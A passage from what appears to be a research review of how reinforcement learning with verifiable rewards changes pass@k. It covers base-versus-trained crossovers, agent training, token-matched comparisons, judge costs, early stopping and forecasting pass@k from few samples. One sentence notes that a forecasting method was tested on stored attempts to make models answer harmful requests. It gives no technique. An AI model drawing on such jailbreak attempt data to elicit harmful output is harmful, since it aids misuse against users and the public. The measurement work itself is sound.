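The results support the sharpening view's claim that RLVR can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k at large k, which happened in both of the 1.5-billion-parameter models on the new benchmark. They do not support a fixed ceiling. DeepScaleR solved 12 questions that its base had missed in 128 samples, although some of these may be chance. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* similarly reports that some questions the model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, but that the model stopped solving a larger number. In that paper, training only on questions with no success in eight samples raised pass@256 above the base model's on hard benchmarks.

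Random guessing cannot explain the crossovers on the new problems, because none of these problems is multiple choice and most wrong answers are plausible results of a calculation. Flawed reasoning could still have reached the right answer by chance, since Yang scored only the final answers. If some of the base model's rare successes came about this way, the true loss would be smaller than 21 or 22 questions.

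AceReason and the fine-tuned model are the best evidence here that training can raise the whole curve, but ProRL's crossover counts against this as a general claim.

The losses matter least to someone who needs a single answer. On DeepScaleR's locked questions, the base model's median success rate was 1.6%, so a checker would have to accept fewer than about 1.6% of wrong answers for an accepted answer to be more likely right than wrong. The trained models' gain at k = 1 doesn't require a checker.

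### Larger models and tasks with several turns

Both public models with well-supported crossovers have 1.5 billion parameters and were tested on competition mathematics. The controlled runs were also small and short, with 17 to 30 times fewer training steps than DeepScaleR or ProRL. These experiments don't show whether a much larger model would settle on wrong answers in the same way.

Yang did not test agents, which act over several turns and see the result of each action. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on such tasks, including programming with test feedback, database queries and a navigation game. The trained models stayed ahead of their base models at every k up to 128. Zhu and colleagues compared the estimated curves without a simultaneous confidence band,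 so they could have missed small losses at large k.

They attribute the gain mainly to better recovery from mistakes. When they planted an error in a program, the trained 4-billion-parameter model solved the task 38.5% of the time, compared with 22.9% for its base model. Drawing more independent samples doesn't let a model correct an earlier mistake, which may be why agents show a different pattern from models that answer in one go.

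The limit on turns affects these comparisons much as the token limit affects those in mathematics. With eight attempts of up to ten turns each, the trained 8-billion-parameter model solved 66.5% of the programming tasks and its base model solved 56.8%. With a quarter of the turns, the trained model solved 31.5%, fewer than the base model's 42.8%. Varying the limit during training raised the trained model's score under the tight limit to 45.5%, above the base model's.

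Supervised fine-tuning may not have the same advantage for agents as in Yang's runs. On the questions that required two dependent searches, Zhai and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on expert examples solved 73 of 100 within 64 attempts, compared with 77 for the base model and 81 for the model trained with GRPO. The fine-tuned model lost seven questions and gained three relative to the base, but chance would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. The evidence that it trails the GRPO model is stronger. Of the ten questions that only one of those two models solved, the GRPO model solved nine, and chance would produce a split that uneven only about 2% of the time.

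## Whether the gain holds at equal cost

Most comparisons of trained and base models use the same k for both, which is fair only if their answers take about the same amount of compute. *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning* (2026) argues that such a comparison is well posed only when inference compute is one of its axes, because a result at one level of compute may not hold at another.

### What a selected answer costs

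A selected answer costs as much as all k samples plus the work of judging them:

cost = k × (tokens per sample) + (judge calls) × (tokens per call).

Tokens are a fair unit for comparing a base model with its trained version because the two are the same size. If the judge is a larger or smaller model, the study should convert both sampling and judging to computation or money. The average length has to include samples that hit the token limit, since these use the most tokens even though they count as wrong.

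Suppose a base model writes 8,000 tokens per answer and its trained version writes 4,000. Eight base samples then use as many tokens as 16 trained ones, so the base model's result at k = 8 should be compared with the trained model's at k = 16. The table applies this to the first of the two invented benchmarks that illustrate Liu's theory, where the base model overtook the trained one at k = 5. The scores are pass@k in percent, and no compute is counted for judging answers.

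| base model's k | tokens | base | trained, same k | trained, same tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,000 | 36.0 | 52.8 | 72.7 |
| 4 | 32,000 | 81.4 | 84.3 | 89.7 |
| 8 | 64,000 | 95.3 | 89.7 | 94.7 |
| 16 | 128,000 | 99.4 | 94.7 | 98.6 |

At k = 8, the base model leads the trained model by 5.6 points when both get the same number of attempts, but by only 0.6 when both get the same number of tokens. Matching tokens moves the point where the base model overtakes the trained model from k = 5 to k = 8. It still overtakes the trained model eventually because, on the hardest questions, 8,000 tokens allow either one base attempt with a 20% chance of success or two trained attempts with a combined chance of about 15%. If the trained model's answers averaged less than about 3,000 tokens, the base model would never overtake it.

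Judging brings the two models' token use per sample proportionally closer. If a judge spends another 4,000 tokens on each answer, a base sample uses 12,000 tokens and a trained one 8,000, so k = 8 for the base model now uses as many tokens as k = 12 for the trained one.

Counting tokens instead of samples can also reduce a gain, since some changes to a model make its answers longer. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, majority voting over ordinary answers from Olmo-3-7B needed 9 samples to match a single answer that began with a well-chosen opening. Those 9 samples used 6.7 times as many tokens as the single answer, because answers with the opening were about a third longer. For the 32-billion-parameter model, matching the single answer took 4 samples and 3.6 times as many tokens.

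*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) compares twenty released pairs of base and trained models under a token limit. It concludes that training mainly helps models finish and makes them more reliable, and rarely extends the range of problems they can solve. Finishing sooner is useful when tokens are limited, but it is weak evidence of what the base model could do with a higher limit.

### How many judge calls selection needs

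The number of judge calls depends on the selection procedure. Scoring 64 answers separately takes 64 calls. A knockout removes one answer per comparison, so it takes 63. Comparing every pair takes 64 × 63 / 2 = 2,016. The judge reads two answers in each comparison, and the last column counts this reading for answers of 4,000 tokens.

| procedure at k = 64 | judge calls | tokens of answers the judge reads |
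|---|---|---|
| single scores | 64 | 256,000 |
| knockout | 63 | 504,000 |
| all pairs | 2,016 | 16.1 million |

Reading a token usually takes less compute than writing one, but a judge that compares every pair of 64 answers reads 63 times as many tokens as the model wrote. Using several judges multiplies the number of calls. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) uses several verifiers to compare two answers on different aspects, and the majority decides. With five verifiers, a knockout among 64 answers would take 315 calls. A knockout can also eliminate a strong answer early, though the paper found that this was rarely a problem.

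More comparisons do not necessarily lead to better choices. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) tested all three procedures on mathematical proofs, and single scores from a well-informed grader beat both kinds of comparison for every number of proofs tested. Landesberg found a large benefit from pairwise judging, but mainly for choosing between two answers, where one comparison is enough.

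Judging can take far more computation than generation when the judge reasons at length. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025) tested a judge that wrote 32 verifications of every solution by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to problems from the MATH benchmark. With the same number of solutions, this judge beat majority voting, and it needed only a quarter as many solutions to match it. When the researchers counted the verifications too, the judge needed 8 times as much computation to match voting. These figures imply that each verification took about as much computation as a solution, since (1 + 32)/4 is roughly 8. The judge beat the best voting result by 3.8%, but only with 128 times the computation.

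### Plotting quality against cost

A researcher can compare two models at equal cost by measuring each model's average cost per sample, including the sample's share of the judging, and plotting quality against total cost on a logarithmic scale. For each budget, the researcher estimates each model's quality at the largest k that fits the budget. The differences between the two estimates on each question give a paired interval, just as at equal k. A bootstrap over questions can also recalculate the average sample lengths, so that the interval includes the uncertainty in the costs.

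The gain per doubling shows whether more samples are still worth buying. If Q(k) is the quality of the selected answer, it is

gain = Q(2k) − Q(k).

Both estimates can come from the same n samples, provided n is at least 2k. If k is chosen in advance, the confidence interval can be calculated with the usual paired method, using each question's gain. If the gains on 400 questions average 2.0 points with a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95% interval is 0.5 to 3.5 points.

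Doubling k doubles the compute used when the judge scores each answer separately. When the judge compares all pairs, doubling k roughly quadruples the compute used for judging, so the gain is meaningful only when plotted against compute. In Sarkar and Baichoo's MMLU-Pro study, the selected answer's accuracy rose by 3.1 points over the six doublings from k = 1 to k = 64, or about half a point per doubling, and the last doubling added 32 samples per question.

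A researcher can use a simultaneous confidence band to account for cost when choosing k. Sarkar and Baichoo express the cost of each k in points of accuracy, subtract it from the middle of the band, and pick the k with the highest result. If the band contains the true curve, accuracy minus cost at the chosen k is below the best possible value by at most the full width of the band.

### Stopping early on easy questions

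With a fixed k, a system spends as many samples on a question it nearly always solves as on one it nearly always fails. If it has an exact checker, it can stop at the first success. For a question with success rate p and a limit of k samples, the average number it draws is

(1 − (1 − p)^k) / p.

If sampling stops at the first correct answer, with a limit of 64 samples, a question with a per-sample success rate of p = 0.5 takes 2 samples on average, and one with p = 0.01 takes about 47. Pass@64 stays the same, but most of the samples now go to hard questions.

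Stopping early also changes the comparison between the two models in the table. With limits of 8 samples for the base model and 16 for the trained one, both still solve about 95% of the questions. Instead of 64,000 tokens per question each, the base model uses about 22,400 and the trained model about 12,400. The trained model uses fewer because it solves the easier questions sooner. If the checker makes mistakes, the penalty for a wrong answer is another reason to draw fewer samples.

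Without a checker, a system can use the model's confidence to decide when to stop sampling. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Self-Calibration* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) asks the model whether its answer is correct and uses the probability of "Yes" as its confidence. This check takes about as much compute as generating ten tokens. The method trains the model so that this probability reflects how often its sampled answers agree, and stops sampling once an answer's confidence exceeds a threshold. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and an average of 16 samples per question, early stopping scored 83.6% on MathQA, compared with 81.0% for ordinary best-of-16.

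However, voting over a fixed number of samples, weighted by the same confidence scores, also reached 83.6%. At this budget, the improvement therefore seems to come from better confidence scores rather than from moving samples to harder questions. The special training contributed little here, since early stopping with the original model's confidence scores reached 83.4%.

Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling with Confidence*, provide better evidence of savings. Their model states its confidence in each answer on a scale from 1 to 10. The system adds up the confidence for each distinct answer, divides by 10, and compares the leading total c₁ with the second total c₂. It stops when the following quantity is high enough:

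∫₀^0.5 x^c₂ (1 − x)^c₁ dx / ∫₀¹ x^c₂ (1 − x)^c₁ dx.

Three identical answers with full confidence give 0.94, while three with a confidence of 5 give 0.82. With a threshold of 0.9, the system would stop in the first case and continue in the second.

The table shows the average number of samples each method needed to match majority voting over 64 samples. Adaptive-Consistency is an earlier method that decides when to stop sampling from the vote counts alone.

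| test questions | fixed voting | Adaptive-Consistency | confidence-based stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| similar to the training data | 64 | 13.7 | 10.9 |
| other text benchmarks | 64 | 12.9 | 5.2 |
| questions with images | 64 | 15.2 | 7.1 |

Most of the saving comes from stopping early, and using confidence adds to it. On the other text benchmarks, voting over 64 samples raised accuracy by less than 0.2 points on questions where the system stopped within four. The extra samples helped mainly on the remaining questions, where accuracy rose from 49.0% to 54.5%.

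These savings are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers adjusted each method's threshold until it matched the accuracy of voting. A deployed system would need a threshold chosen on other questions. The method also depends on well-calibrated confidence, and it helped the model little before the special training.

### When to count the cost of training

Whether to count the cost of training depends on the decision the comparison informs. Someone choosing between two existing models should ignore it, because they can't recover the money. It is also irrelevant to whether training changed what a model can solve. A comparison of two training methods should give both the same training budget, because otherwise the better result may only reflect more training.

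Someone deciding whether to train a model should divide the training compute over the questions the model will answer. A common approximation is that generating a token takes 2 operations per parameter and training on it takes another 6. A reinforcement learning run that generates and learns from a billion tokens therefore uses as much compute as generating 4 billion. If the trained model saves 10,000 tokens per question at equal quality, as in the example with early stopping, the savings equal the training compute after 400,000 questions. The calculation should also include any compute used to train a special judge or confidence score.

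### Why average coverage can follow a power law

Measuring a curve at large k takes a lot of compute, even if nobody plans to use that many samples. At 8,000 tokens per answer, 1,024 samples for each of 1,000 questions take 8.2 billion tokens for one model, and a confidence band that is valid at every k can take more compute than the curve itself. Researchers therefore try to predict performance at large k from fewer samples.

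Such predictions are difficult because of the power law described earlier: each question's failure rate falls exponentially with k, but the average can fall much more slowly if enough questions have success rates near zero. Schaeffer and colleagues derive the power law for success rates that follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1 with density proportional to

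p^(α−1) · (1 − p)^(β−1).

Multiplying this density by (1 − p)^k, the chance that all k samples fail, has the same effect as replacing β with β + k. The average failure rate is therefore the ratio of the two densities' normalizing constants:

Γ(α + β) · Γ(β + k) / [Γ(β) · Γ(α + β + k)],

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For large k, Γ(β + k)/Γ(α + β + k) is close to k^(−α), so the unsolved share is approximately a constant times k^(−α).

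After k samples, the unsolved questions are mostly those with success rates below about 1/k. Under the Beta distribution, the share of such questions is proportional to k^(−α). The smaller α is, the more questions have success rates near zero. Halving the unsolved share takes 4 times as many samples if α = 0.5 and 32 times as many if α = 0.2.

Schaeffer and colleagues fitted exponents for the Pythia models on 128 MATH problems, ranging from 0.19 for the 70-million-parameter model to 0.37 for the 12-billion-parameter model. Their curve for the larger model gives a pass@k of about 47% at k = 100, 73% at k = 1,000 and 87% at k = 10,000.

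### Predicting pass@k from fewer samples

The simplest way to forecast pass@k is to fit a straight line to the measured points on logarithmic axes and extend it. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) note that the points are not independent, because they share the same samples, and that some are noisier than others. They also note that the slope at small k may differ from the slope at large k.

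For example, suppose the unsolved share is 0.8/k + 0.1/k^0.2. It falls from 90% at k = 1 to 14% at k = 10, mostly because of the first term. On log-log axes, a straight line through these two points gives 0.4% at k = 1,000. The true figure is 2.6%, because the second term dominates by then.

Kazdan and colleagues instead estimate the distribution of success rates. If a question's rate comes from a Beta distribution, the probability of s successes in b samples is

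C(b, s) · B(s + α, b − s + β) / B(α, β),

where B is the Beta function, the constant that makes the Beta density integrate to 1. They choose the α and β that make the observed counts for all questions most likely, then calculate the average pass@k for that distribution. A question with no successes needs no special treatment, and questions can have different numbers of samples.

They use this flexibility to concentrate on hard questions. Each new sample goes to the question with the fewest successes so far, with ties going to the one with the fewest attempts. For a simpler estimator, they prove that the best number of samples for a question is proportional to √(p(1 − p)^(2k−1)), where p is the question's success rate. This is largest at p = 1/(2k), so a forecast for k = 1,000 should focus on questions with a success rate of about 1 in 2,000.

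The method was tested on stored data with 10,000 attempts per problem, including results from Brown and colleagues' study and attempts to make models answer harmful requests. Small subsets of the attempts were used to predict pass@k for k up to 1,000. Straight-line forecasts often exceeded 100%. An earlier method, which sorted estimated success rates into bins before fitting a Beta distribution, consistently underestimated coverage at large k. The new method predicted pass@k most accurately across models and datasets, and for some models its mean squared error was less than a tenth of the others'.

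They also ran a simulation with 64 problems, only 256 samples in total, and a target of k = 1,000. The table gives typical errors in percentage points, calculated as the square roots of their mean squared errors.

| method | equal samples per problem | more samples for hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| earlier binned fit | 17 | 5 |
| new fit | 0.4 | 0.2 |

This simulation favours the new method because the success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, which is itself a Beta distribution. On the real data, Kazdan and colleagues could not clearly separate the benefit of extra samples for hard problems from the benefit of the better fit. Their stored data also can't measure success rates below about 1 in 10,000.

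A different kind of forecast predicts an expensive model's pass@k from cheaper models. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, did this for Pythia models on GSM8K and MATH. One of their formulas uses the computation C spent on pretraining:

−log(pass@k) = E + A / C^b,

with separate values of E, A and b for each k. On GSM8K, E fell to nearly zero by about k = 100, so the model's success with many attempts showed no sign of levelling off as pretraining grew.

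Predicting the largest model's results reliably at k = 1 or 100 required results from a model with at least about a hundredth of its pretraining computation. At k = 10,000, it required about a thirtieth, and the relative errors were larger. Formulas based on model size and training tokens predicted about as well as formulas based on the probability the model gave to reference solutions. This approach can avoid training a large model just to test it, but it still requires many samples from the smaller ones. It also does not cover the effect of RLVR, since all the models were only pretrained.

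### Why n samples cannot settle much larger k

Every forecast of pass@k for k > n depends on an assumption about success rates that cannot be fully checked from the samples. For a question with success rate p, the probability of c successes in n samples is C(n, c) · p^c · (1 − p)^(n−c), which contains no power of p above n. Even with unlimited questions, the data therefore determine only the averages of p, p², ..., p^n across questions. Pass@k for k > n also depends on the averages of higher powers.

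For example, one sample per question (n = 1) cannot distinguish the three imaginary benchmarks, which all had a pass@1 of 50% but pass@2 values ranging from 50% to 75%.

More samples rule out more possibilities but still give little information about questions with tiny success rates. Suppose a model easily solves 900 of 1,000 questions, and the other 100 either all have a success rate of 0 or all have a success rate of 1 in 10,000. With 256 samples per question, the model would leave 100 questions unsolved in the first case and about 97 in the second. At k = 10,000, coverage would be 90% in the first case and 96% in the second.

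A fitted Beta distribution assumes that every question can be solved with enough samples, because it never gives a positive share of questions a success rate of exactly zero. Kazdan and colleagues show the problem using a benchmark in which half the questions have a success rate of 0.3 and the rest are impossible. Their forecast was too high when they divided the samples equally, but it got close to the true 50% much faster when they gave more samples to the unsolved questions.

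The assumption matters even more for crossovers. If separate fits give the base model a larger α than the trained model, the forecast puts the base model ahead at large enough k, even if its curve was lower at every measured k. The predicted crossover depends on the shape of the fitted distributions near zero.
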